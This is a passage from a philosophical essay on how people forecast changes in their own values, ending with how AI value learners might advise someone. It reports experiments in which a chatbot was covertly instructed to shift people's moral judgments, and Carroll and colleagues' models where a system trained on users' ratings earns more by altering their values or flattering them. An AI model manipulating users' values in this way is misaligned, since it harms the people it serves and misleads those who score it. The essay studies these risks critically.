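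On average, the students predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than their later ratings showed. They also remembered less change than had occurred, so a tendency to exaggerate past change doesn't seem to explain the 2013 result. The statistical objection still applies, though, and ratings are also noisy, so someone who rates herself 6 today and 7 two weeks later may not have changed at all. When Molouki and colleagues gave their personality questions to a separate group twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.80 for the five-question version and 0.92 for the ten-question version. The ten-question version was the only measure that didn't follow the general pattern, as we would expect if some of the apparent change was noise.

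Their findings about the direction of change are more useful, because noise should push scores up about as often as down. The researchers asked 100 other people which changes they would welcome and counted those as improvements. The table gives the first study's personality results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of people in each.

| | Change they predicted | Change in their ratings |
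|---|---|---|
| 78 students whose ratings fell | +3.6 | −12.3 |
| 77 students whose ratings rose | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| All 155 | +5.7 | +0.3 |

The first two rows make the students look worse at forecasting than they were, since any imperfect forecast will be too high for the people who turn out worst. The last row, which doesn't have this problem, shows that the students expected to improve but on average did not change. Their predictions were still somewhat informative, because those who improved had predicted more improvement than those who declined.

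The researchers found a similar pattern for values and suggest that people's hopes for themselves influence their predictions. If so, a person's second-order preferences will affect her forecast of her first-order ones. Giang wants to become less serious, so he may be too confident that seeing more of Gail will have that effect. Aneri doesn't want to become conformist, so she may underestimate how much the police would change her. The researchers left conformity out of this part of the analysis because the raters didn't think an increase in it was either good or bad, but a decline in self-direction counted as a change for the worse.

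These studies covered young people over short periods. Everyone in the second study was leaving college, and it included nobody who had considered the change and decided against it.

### Predicting satisfaction

MIDUS followed older adults for longer, but its relevant question was about life satisfaction rather than values. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used answers from 2,390 Americans who rated their lives in three waves, about nine years apart, from 0 for the worst life possible to 10 for the best. In the second wave, at an average age of 55, they also predicted their rating ten years later. Their predictions were too high for 41%, right for 32% and too low for 27%. People under 60 tended to predict ratings that were too high, and people over 60 ratings that were too low.

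Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change, contrary to the end of history illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average satisfaction had stayed level only because some people's rose while others' fell. When they measured the size of each person's change regardless of direction, they found that people had underestimated it by 0.15 of a point. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, answered that the direction of each person's change also matters. By their count, 36% of people had expected too little change in either direction, 26% too much, and 38% the right amount.

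These results are compatible, and 0.15 of a point is small on a scale from 0 to 10. For anyone making a decision, Busseri and Harris make the stronger argument. A man who is thinking of adopting needs to know whether he would be happier as a parent, and hearing that his satisfaction will change by about a point, up or down, doesn't help him much.

Other correlations in the 2019 paper matter more for him. People's predictions correlated with their later satisfaction at 0.36, while their satisfaction when they made the predictions correlated with it at 0.52, and their satisfaction nine years before that at 0.45. So a 55-year-old's current satisfaction would be a better guide to her satisfaction at 64 than her own prediction. But most of these people were probably not about to transform their lives, and present satisfaction is a good guide mainly when life goes on much as before.

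Most of this research comes from Western countries. According to The Psychologist, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura analysed data on about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans and found cultural differences in how prone people are to the end of history illusion.

### Do recruits change, or were they like that already?

In the story about Aneri, Pettigrew assumes that police training would probably make her value conformity more. Police officers may well value conformity more than other people do, but this could be because people whose values already suit the job choose it (selection) or because the job changes their values (socialisation). If selection explains the whole difference, the values of serving officers don't help predict how the job would affect Aneri's.

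In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) tried to separate self-selection, in which people choose lives that suit their values, from socialisation, in which those lives change their values. They followed new police recruits through training, psychology and business students through part of their studies, and Polish migrants after their move to Britain. They measured each group's values soon after the start, compared them with those of a relevant sample, and measured them again later. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives at the first measurement. Socialisation was more evident the more a person's life had changed, and most evident among the migrants, who had a new country and language as well as new work.

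Bardi and colleagues suggest why a job alone might change people's values less. An officer who values self-direction can pursue it in her hobbies, or find a post designing new programmes for trainees. This makes Pettigrew's assumption less safe than it sounds, at least for the training period. But a career lasts much longer than training, and some recruits may have begun to change between applying and filling in the first questionnaire. Bardi and colleagues also cite a study of military service that measured agreeableness, a personality trait. Less agreeable people were more likely to choose the military, and they became less agreeable after they joined.

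The average recruit's experience is also a poor guide to how Aneri would fare. Most people in the police study had values that suited the work, so they had little reason to change. Aneri values self-direction and would find the job frustrating, so she might change more than they did, or she might resign.

In four longitudinal studies, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009, *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*) found that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. If Aneri came to care more about conformity, she should therefore expect to care less about self-direction, even if she can't say by how much.

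*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, another longitudinal study, reports that as people grew older, they became less materialistic and self-interested and more concerned with the groups they belonged to. Fernando is therefore more likely to end up wanting to give his pension to his children than to spend it on himself. But over three years, people's values relative to other people's were nearly as stable as their personality traits, so Fernando's current values also help predict his later ones.

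### Guessing from what is familiar

People can compare an option they have never experienced with things they know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) modelled uncertainty about such options and concluded that people can make informed decisions about them. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has eaten only red and green grapes can be fairly sure that a yellow one won't taste wildly different, and someone who has never eaten a grape can reason from other fruit.

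Imagining a new experience by combining familiar ones is a good answer to the ignorance problem when the person stays the same. A new grape is easy to judge because the person will taste it with her present preferences. A man who imagines being a parent by combining babysitting, tiredness and love for his nephews will also value each of these as he does now. He may predict the tiredness correctly and still be wrong about how much he will mind it. Crockett mentions data suggesting that people do base their estimates of transformative options on their current values. If so, they are likely to underestimate how much their later selves will differ from their present ones.

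In reply to Paul, Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli. It found that people were no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones, which counts against Paul's view that new experiences pose a special problem for prediction. But people may predict both poorly, and a person can predict that she will feel happy without knowing what she will come to care about.

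### Asking people who have already chosen

It might be simpler to ask people who have made the choice. Crockett cites a 2024 paper by Hechtlinger and colleagues, who studied life's most important decisions, to support the claim that many of these decisions are transformative. Crockett also recommends the paper's method of letting people describe such experiences in their own words. This is a good way to find out which choices people think changed them, since researchers writing their own list could easily miss some. But people looking back describe only the lives they led, using values shaped by those lives.

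Surveys of parental regret have the same weakness. A low rate of regret doesn't establish that having children was good for the parents. The mother in Harman's example, who had a child at fourteen, wouldn't say she regretted it, though she may think it would have been better to wait. A parent who admits to regret is more informative, because she has had to set aside her love for her child to answer. But her answer doesn't show how she would have felt without children. Long-term studies avoid asking for this comparison by measuring satisfaction before and after a birth, but they still need similar people who had no child, to separate the effects of the baby from those of getting older.

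Averages have another problem here, because most people who choose parenthood want it. The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story, who feared that a child would make him boring, can learn little from parents who never had such doubts. He would learn more from people who shared his doubts, both those who had children and those who didn't. Moss's warning about groups that nobody has surveyed applies to him, since people who nearly decided against having children are such a group.

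### When the scale changes

Disabled people often rate their lives higher than non-disabled people think they would rate life with the same disability. Non-disabled people may forecast badly because they picture the loss and forget about friends, work and television, which would still take up most of the day. Or disabled people may have come to value different things, as Paul would expect. The two groups may also use the rating scale differently.

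Suppose a keen climber rates his life 8 out of 10, loses the use of his legs, and two years later rates his life 8 again. The best life he could imagine used to be full of climbing, but it no longer is. On his old scale, he might rate his present life 6, so the same rating doesn't mean his life is as good by his old standard. The MIDUS question is open to this kind of shift because it defines 10 as the best life possible, and people's ideas of what is possible change, as they did for Pettigrew's Michael, who kept imagining worse tortures.

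When a change in someone's life also changes the scale he rates it on, two identical ratings can't show that the change made no difference to him, and a higher rating can't show that it made his life better. Asking him to use his old scale may not help, because Crockett raises the possibility that people who are transformed lose their knowledge of what things used to be like for them. The climber may still be right about his life, since his new standard may be the better one, especially if he used to think nothing mattered except climbing. A change of scale is also no reason to dismiss what disabled people report, since new parents and police officers may change their scales too, and outsiders' forecasts also depend on a scale.

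### A study that would settle more

Crockett wrote in April 2026 that transformative experiences are hard to produce in a laboratory. Psychedelic drugs are an exception, and researchers have recorded lasting changes after giving them to volunteers. Others have studied people at spiritual events and mass gatherings. But taking a drug in a laboratory doesn't involve choosing between careers or deciding whether to have a child, and Crockett suggests that researchers may need to follow people over long periods.

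A better study would begin before people had decided. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who, like Aneri, had offers from both the police and another employer. Participants would rate their present values, say which values they would like to have, and predict what their values would be in five years on each path. The researchers would then follow everyone, including those who turned the police down. Molouki and colleagues came close to this, but their study had no group that had refused the change.

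People who declined to become police officers would show how much values change without police work, but they couldn't test their own predictions about becoming officers. Researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did join, and could never be sure they had matched the two groups on everything that mattered. If the police had more suitable applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, the comparison would be much fairer, though it would then include people who wanted to join and couldn't.

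Instead of predicting a single score, each person could also say how likely she thought it was that conformity would become more important to her, become less important or stay about the same. If she is good at this, the things she calls 30% likely will happen about 30% of the time, and her uncertainty wouldn't count as an illusion. Repeating the questionnaire after two weeks would show how much of the change was noise. To check whether people had started using the rating scale differently, the researchers could ask everyone to rate the same few described lives at the beginning and the end. If a woman's rating of a librarian's quiet life rose from 5 to 7 after she joined the police, either her taste or her use of the scale could have changed. If her ratings of every life rose by two points, including lives that had nothing to do with conformity, a change in her use of the scale would be the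 more likely explanation.

Aneri can't wait five years for the results. But she could find a few officers who joined with doubts like hers and a few people who had the same doubts and took another job, and ask both groups what they had expected.

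## Which changes of value give the later self authority

If Aneri joins the police, she expects to come to approve of a police officer's values. How much that approval should count may depend on how she comes by it. Both a good education and indoctrination can leave someone certain that her new values are right, so we can't tell from her approval alone which one she has had.

Governments face the same difficulty when they defend "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The usual defence is that a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have considered policies that also change what people prefer, so that a policy helps to create the preferences by which people judge it. Suppose a company could post new employees abroad unless they object, or keep them at home unless they ask to go. Most employees go along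 with whichever policy the company adopts, and after three years they are glad they did. Both policies then succeed by the employees' own judgment, so the company can't use that standard to choose between them.

A later self's approval therefore needs further support. It might count because she took part in the change, because her earlier self would accept how the change came about, because the approval lasts as she learns more and time passes, or because her new values are better. We can try these tests on Jane, who is learning to love music, on the young woman who joins a cult, and on a third person from a recent experiment.

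### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people in Hong Kong (average age 23). Each participant rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again.

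For four of the acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to change the participant's rating without revealing its aim. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as the pressure the teacher was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot emphasized harms and duties. For the other four acts, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven people rated all the acts a third time about two weeks later. The table gives the average ratings.

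| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers also report Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large. For the stricter ratings, d was 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, though the paper's abstract gives the second figure as 2.07. For the more lenient ratings, it was 0.83 and then 1.05. On another measure, which combines both directions and compares the persuasive conversations with the neutral ones, d was only 0.18 at first and 0.41 two weeks later.

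Some of the lasting effect may not come from the chatbot, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one nearer the middle the next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The researchers checked for this drift using acts that participants hadn't discussed. High ratings of these acts had not fallen straight after the neutral conversations, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. They had fallen by the third rating, so drift may explain part of the remaining leniency. Participants also rated the same eight acts each time and could have repeated answers they remembered.

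The new judgments didn't reliably change how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is plausible, but someone can notice a salesman's aim and still like him, and the researchers don't report asking participants directly whether they noticed.

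Suppose a participant called Kit first gives the teacher a 7. After five minutes with the chatbot he gives her a 6, and two weeks later he still gives her a 6 and is content with it.

### Taking part in the change

Callard's test is whether the person worked at the change herself. Jane and the cult recruit both did, so Callard can exclude the recruit only by judging the cult's values rather than the recruit's efforts.

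Kit's case is harder to classify. The chatbot had instructions to ask for his reasons, invite him to restate the case in his own words and end each reply with a question, so he did a good share of the thinking. But he wasn't trying to change his mind, and he didn't know that the chatbot was trying to change it.

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, part of a series of posts about value change and AI, argues that people's values are malleable and that a change of value can be legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it happens, whatever value results. To support this, she describes three people who all come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. Another joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. The third watches more and more jazz videos because a recommendation algorithm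 keeps offering them. Since all three end up with the same harmless taste, an objection to the cult's methods can't be an objection to jazz itself.

She proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. The concert-goer does well by this standard and the cult member does badly. She thinks the third case is mixed because nobody forces the viewer to watch, but the algorithm mainly serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive viewing.

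This test separates Jane from the recruit better than Callard's. Jane can drop the class in any week of the term, but by the time the recruit has doubts, she may have given the cult her savings and lost touch with her friends. Kit could have closed the conversation whenever he liked, which seems to count in the chatbot's favour, but he had no reason to, because he thought he was only talking. Being able to stop a change is of little use to someone who doesn't know it is happening, so the test should also require that the person knows about it.

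Taken strictly, though, it is too demanding. A new mother can't slow or stop what is happening to her, and hardly anyone thinks this makes her love for her child illegitimate. She did control whether to begin, and she knew she couldn't go back. That control seems to be enough when people understand roughly what they are starting, but to count for much less when someone has misled them, as cults usually do. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out a change for the better. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button also gave people a way to back out.

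### Accepting the method beforehand

Another test is whether the earlier self would accept the method if someone described it to her. Jane would, since she devised much of it, including the chocolate. The recruit would probably refuse if an older member told her on the first evening that the group would keep her short of sleep, discourage her from seeing her family and praise her whenever she stopped asking questions. Kit agreed to a conversation without being told that the chatbot had been instructed to lower his rating. If the researchers had told him, he might still have agreed out of curiosity, but he would have listened differently.

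This test lets the present self protect her values without forbidding them to change. But a narrow-minded person can use it to avoid learning anything. The young woman who grew up believing that women shouldn't study would reject a university course if someone told her it would change her mind.

It helps to ask whether a person would accept the same method if it led somewhere else, because someone who approves of a method only when it leads to her own side doesn't really approve of the method. The woman who objects to the course presumably accepts lectures, books and open argument for learning about farming or medicine, so her objection is to where the course would lead her. The recruit, however, wouldn't accept lost sleep and separation from the family as a way for a rival group to win over her brother. Kit would hardly think it fair for a chatbot to secretly work on his sister until she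 found hitting students more acceptable.

Still, accepting a change of values doesn't guarantee that the new values reflect good judgment. Suppose a man books a retreat that openly promises to break down his resistance until he believes in its founder. He knows what he is paying for, and nobody has wronged him when it works. He has chosen to become a believer, much as a smoker might choose hypnosis to quit. But his later certainty isn't evidence that the founder deserves his belief, because the retreat would have made him just as certain about anyone. Someone deciding whether to go shouldn't count his enthusiasm as a recommendation.

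### Approval that survives time

People often trust a change of heart more once it has lasted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), another experiment with chatbots, found a change that did not last. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy to live. After each dilemma, participants answered 19 new questions about their own values.

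The groups differed only at the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The fourth group instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any value.

After talking with a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal values, such as independence and success, relative to social ones, such as tradition, security and other people's welfare. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale built from six-point answers (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Nearly all of the shift came from a higher priority for values such as achievement and power, while people's concern for others hardly fell.

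By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences between the chatbot groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they had moved. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time thinking about the dilemma could explain some of the shift.

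The two experiments can't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts while accidental influence fades, because they measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked participants to judge the same acts three times, while Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities with new questions after new dilemmas. A person can easily keep a new opinion about one teacher while her general priorities stay the same.

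Even if the pattern is real, it counts against using how long a change lasts as a test of its authority. By that test, Kit's 6 has more authority than the priorities of the people who talked over a dilemma, because his lasted two weeks and theirs were gone by the next task. Yet his chatbot was secretly steering him, while theirs was instructed to leave the judgment to them. Values instilled by a cult that keeps its members for thirty years would have even more authority. How long a change lasts depends on how strongly its cause affected the person and how often she is reminded of it, and both lies and good reasons can have strong effects.

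Fading doesn't discredit a change of values either. A man comes home from a funeral resolved to ring his mother every Sunday, and by the end of the month he has stopped. He probably saw his life more clearly on the day of the funeral than when he stopped ringing her.

A short-lived change of values can also have lasting results. Someone who talks over the job in another city with a chatbot might accept it during the few minutes when her career seems most important to her, then live for years with a choice based on priorities she had dropped by dinner time. She didn't hold those priorities before the conversation and won't hold them while doing the job, so it is hard to see why the choice should depend on them. She can protect herself by waiting until the next day to send the acceptance.

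### Approval that survives information

How a change came about is a better guide to the later self's authority than when it happened. Suppose someone tells Kit that the chatbot was instructed to lower his rating, and that it would have argued the opposite case about the same teacher if he had started at 3. He may go back to 7, in which case the 6 depended on his not knowing this. Or he may stay at 6 because the chatbot mentioned that the teacher's own school had punished her this way, which he thinks makes her less to blame. He would have accepted that point from a friend with no stake in the matter, so he has learned something even though the chatbot wasn't trying to teach him. Researchers could add this to such an experiment with little extra work, by telling half the participants about the chatbot's instructions before asking for the last rating.

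Jane's love of music should survive almost anything she learns about her class. If she finds out that the teacher picked the symphony because it was the only recording the college owned, she will like it as much as before.

A change of value that survives learning the truth may still lack authority, however. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers had warned them about its bias. Kit may likewise stay at 6 after hearing the truth only because the push was strong, so he also needs to be able to say what persuaded him.

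The recruit presents a deeper problem, because a cult can teach its members to discount bad news. If the elders have taught her that outsiders will slander the group because they fear the truth, she will take a newspaper report about the group's finances as confirmation, and her approval will survive the information. It would be fairer to ask whether anything could change the recruit's mind. Jane would admit that the class hadn't worked if she went a year without wanting to hear any music.

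### Learning and distortion in real conversations

The recruit's elders and Kit's chatbot were both trying to change someone. In ordinary use a chatbot may have no such aim, and people may ask it what to value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during a week in December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, and Claude models rated the conversations.

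They count a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning it doesn't fit the person's own values. Since a conversation rarely reveals those values, they mostly measured the potential for distortion, which depends on how far the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot. They sorted conversations into four levels, and their guidelines give examples of each.

* None: over ten messages, a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The chatbot asks what she has considered and what matters most to her, and she reaches her own conclusion.
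* Mild: a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates, and the chatbot says that it was.
* Moderate: a user wants to study art, but her parents want engineering. The chatbot tells her that her parents are right and that she should listen to them.
* Severe: a user asks more than 40 times whether he is a good person, or says that he trusts the chatbot's judgment above his own about his divorce, his children and his work.

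Under this scheme, a user who learns something does the reasoning herself, and arguing back is a sign that she is. The stakes and the chatbot's confidence also matter, so one firm answer about which career to choose can do more harm than several about which car to buy.

The researchers found severe potential for distorted value judgments in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, or 150 to 1,500 of those in their sample. They also measured the potential for distorted beliefs and for actions that don't fit the user's values. Counting moderate and severe cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. These figures are rough. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still disagree a good deal.

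They also looked for distortion that had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. They rightly warn against reading much into this. Their main sign of a distorted value judgment was the user expressing regret in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed completely would feel no regret, so such a search can miss the most successful indoctrination.

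Users' approval was no better as a guide. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of favourable ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users were much less pleased when they had come to regret a judgment or an action, but by then they had noticed the problem themselves.

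The scheme misses two kinds of case. First, it doesn't count a chatbot's agreement with values the user already holds as distortion. If the recruit writes that her elders are wise and that she ought to obey them, and the chatbot warmly agrees, the conversation would pass. The scheme therefore protects whatever values a person brings to the conversation, much as Pettigrew's closeness weights do. Second, Kit's conversation would probably also pass. The chatbot never declared the teacher right or wrong, asked Kit plenty of questions and left him to draw his own conclusion. Only its instructions, which the user never sees, show that it had chosen the conclusion in advance.

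### Better values

The remaining test asks whether the new values are an improvement, regardless of how the person came to hold them. Jane's are an improvement if music is worth loving, while the recruit's are not unless the cult has something to teach. For Kit, the answer depends on whether hitting a sleepy student is slightly less wrong than he used to think. The chatbot's efforts are no evidence either way, because it chose which way to push him by looking at his rating and not at what the teacher did, so if he is now closer to the truth, that is luck.

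An improvement in someone's values can matter even when the method that produced it was bad. In the version of Parfit's story where the young Russian despises the peasants, he is ashamed of this in middle age. Suppose a doctor caused the shame by secretly hypnotising him. The doctor has wronged him, but the peasants' claim to the land is as good as it would be if he had changed by reading novels, and his wife still shouldn't hold him to the plan he made when he despised them. His new values deserve to be followed because they are better, and the hypnosis doesn't make them worse.

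So the tests of method have a more limited purpose than Ammann's word "legitimate" suggests. They help establish whether a later self's approval is evidence that its values are better. Someone who already knows that the later values are better doesn't need that evidence. But usually nobody knows this in advance, so it matters whether the later self approves because it sees more or because it sees less.

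This helps to distinguish two people whom Pettigrew's closeness weights treat alike: the would-be engineer with a place at the school whose graduates are so delighted, and the young woman who thinks women shouldn't study. A university normally lets its students read its critics, argue with their teachers and leave. If the school forbids these things, its graduates' delight shows only what the school can do to people, and the would-be engineer can ignore it. If the school allows them and its graduates are still delighted, she needs a different objection, such as that a life without engineering is a worse life for someone with her gifts, however happy it makes her.

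The way police work would change Aneri's values doesn't discredit the officer she would become. She knows roughly what the job does to people, nobody has hidden it from her, and she can resign. The officer's contentment is therefore a real fact about how that life would go for her. But the right to resign protects her less over time, because the change she might want to escape also removes her wish to escape it. If she joins and has doubts, she should take them most seriously in the first few months.

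## Whose values an AI system should follow when it can change them

Suppose Aneri asks an AI careers assistant which contract to sign. The assistant is a value learner, an AI system that infers what a person wants and acts on that. It can study her past choices and her answers to its questions, but it faces the same difficulty she does, because she rates police work 3 now and would rate it 10 as an officer. Its advice also affects which values she ends up with. If its developers score it by how satisfied she is, it can raise its score by changing her values instead of serving her.

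Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, which puts it in roughly the position of the Russian nobleman's wife. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries produced more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

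Nobody has to intend this. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores, and some behaviour earns them by altering the person who gives them.

### A model that includes the person

Engineers usually describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function, which does the job of a utility function and stays the same throughout, gives each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

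Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They write θ for the cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she rates things, including her beliefs and moods. The system's actions can now alter the person as well as the world, so the model needs this probability at every step:

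P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

Each reward function can rate any step, including steps the person takes while she has a different reward function. Aneri has an opinion of the work she might do as an officer, and if she became one she would have an opinion of conservation work. When no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, the researchers call the situation normatively ambiguous.

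In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his ordinary views, Bob rates a step 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system's goal is to maximize the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it should therefore convert him.

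In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates when tired. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. The numbers and probabilities are the same as in Bob's case, yet most people would judge the trainer more favorably than Bob's system. A rule that uses only the numbers can't treat the two cases differently. The model could include more detail, such as whether the system misled Bob, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that it could include everything that matters.

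### Four ways to advise Aneri

How Aneri's options rank depends heavily on the scoring rule. We can divide her working life into two periods, the first with her present values and the second after the job has changed them. She gives police work 3 in the first period and 10 in the second, and gives conservation work 5 in both. We can also add an invented third option, in which she keeps her temporary job filing documents, to which she gives 1, and the assistant sends her daily messages praising filing until she gives it 11. We assume that all these numbers are on one scale.

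If the assistant scores police work by her initial values, it uses her present numbers for both periods and gets 3 + 3 = 6. Scoring by her final values gives 10 + 10 = 20, and scoring by her values at each moment gives 3 + 10 = 13. A weighted average of the first two scores, with 0.75 on her initial values, gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 20 = 9.5.

| Scoring rule | Police | Conservation | Filing, with praise | Recommendation |
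|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 6 | 10 | 2 | Conservation |
| Final values | 20 | 10 | 22 | Filing |
| Values at each moment | 13 | 10 | 12 | Police |
| Weighted average (0.75 initial) | 9.5 | 10 | 7 | Conservation |

If the assistant scores jobs by the values she will end up with, it picks filing, which she now thinks is nearly worthless, because it can raise her opinion of filing more than her opinion of any other job.

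Scoring by the moment avoids this only because the example is short. Over ten periods, police work would score 3 + 9 × 10 = 93 and filing 1 + 9 × 11 = 100. Filing moves ahead in the fourth period, once its higher later ratings outweigh its worse start. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If changing her allows a higher long-run average rating than any available without the change, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is always to change her.

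The assistant's recommendation depends on the weights in the average. If her initial values have a weight above 5/7, it recommends conservation. Between 1/3 and 5/7 it recommends the police, and below 1/3 it recommends filing. Aneri also found the 5/7 limit when she did Pettigrew's calculation for herself. But when she chose the weights, she could at least ask herself how close she felt to the officer. An assistant with a million users would probably use weights that somebody at the company had picked.

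Following a person's initial values gives the most sensible advice here, but it has a drawback that a two-period example doesn't show. If Aneri joined the police anyway and had been happy there for ten years, an assistant that still used her initial values would keep sending her advertisements for conservation jobs.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which reward functions should count, which they call notions of alignment.

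| Notion | How it scores what the system does | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Rates each step by the person's values at that step | Pays the system for turning her into someone who gives higher ratings |
| Final reward | Rates every step by her values at the end | Ignores whatever she wanted before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | Rates every step by her values at the start | Keeps her old values in force, and can still change her |
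| Natural shifts reward | Rates each step by the values she would probably have had by then without the system | Can't help her to improve on that course, and can still change her for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Uses real-time reward, but allows only policies that leave her values to develop as they would have without the system | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Rates only the next step, by her current values | Overlooks later harm and makes the system less capable |
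| Privileged reward | Rates every step by one set of values that someone has chosen as correct | Needs someone to make that choice, and can lead her away from the chosen values |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of values she could come to have, then picks one that no other allowed policy improves on | Often allows only inaction |

They find that each of the eight notions either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Because they use small invented examples with numbers they chose, they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. The notions fail even when the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her, so knowing Aneri better wouldn't fix any of them.

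Some existing systems resemble these notions. Recommender systems that learn over many steps from clicks use something like real-time reward, since each click expresses what the user likes at that moment. Developers train many chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers. This resembles final reward and rewards flattery, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Both comparisons need simplifying assumptions.

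Carroll and colleagues argue that a system scored by someone's initial values can still have a reason to change them, using an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. By his initial values, an assistant should keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he becomes. Using the values he would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because without it he would never become a poet and would go on wanting to be one.

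Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. Converting Bob takes three steps to produce a benefit, so a system that looks only one step ahead would leave him alone. But it would also show people clickbait, which they like more than news until it makes them distrust all the recommendations. A system that looked further ahead would take this loss of trust into account, but if it looked far enough ahead, it would also convert Bob.

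Another of their examples is an objection to real-time reward in particular. A person in his usual state assigns a reward of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, he assigns them 25 and 20. He prefers being left alone in either state, but over ten steps the system earns 0 + 9 × 20 = 180 by influencing him at every step and 50 by leaving him alone. They think the system should respect a preference that all his possible selves share. But Pettigrew's cafeteria has the same structure, and there he should take the pill that makes him love both desserts. If the numbers are on one scale, the influenced man is far better off. The stronger objection is that the system made this choice for him, whereas Pettigrew would choose the pill himself.

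ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") shows the drawback of caution most clearly. It works well for a character called Taylor, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. Every self Taylor might become agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. It is less helpful to Aneri. If she would take the conservation job without advice, the assistant can't recommend the police, because her present values give police work 6 over the two periods and conservation 10. If she would join the police without advice, it can't recommend conservation, because the values she would have as an officer give conservation 2 and police work 20. Either way, it has to endorse what she was already going to do. If she would otherwise have no job, and every self gave that 0, both jobs would pass, but neither would be better than the other by every self's values.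 ParetoUD guarantees that no possible Aneri can complain about the advice, but it doesn't help her choose between the jobs in any of these cases.

### The philosophers' answers as instructions

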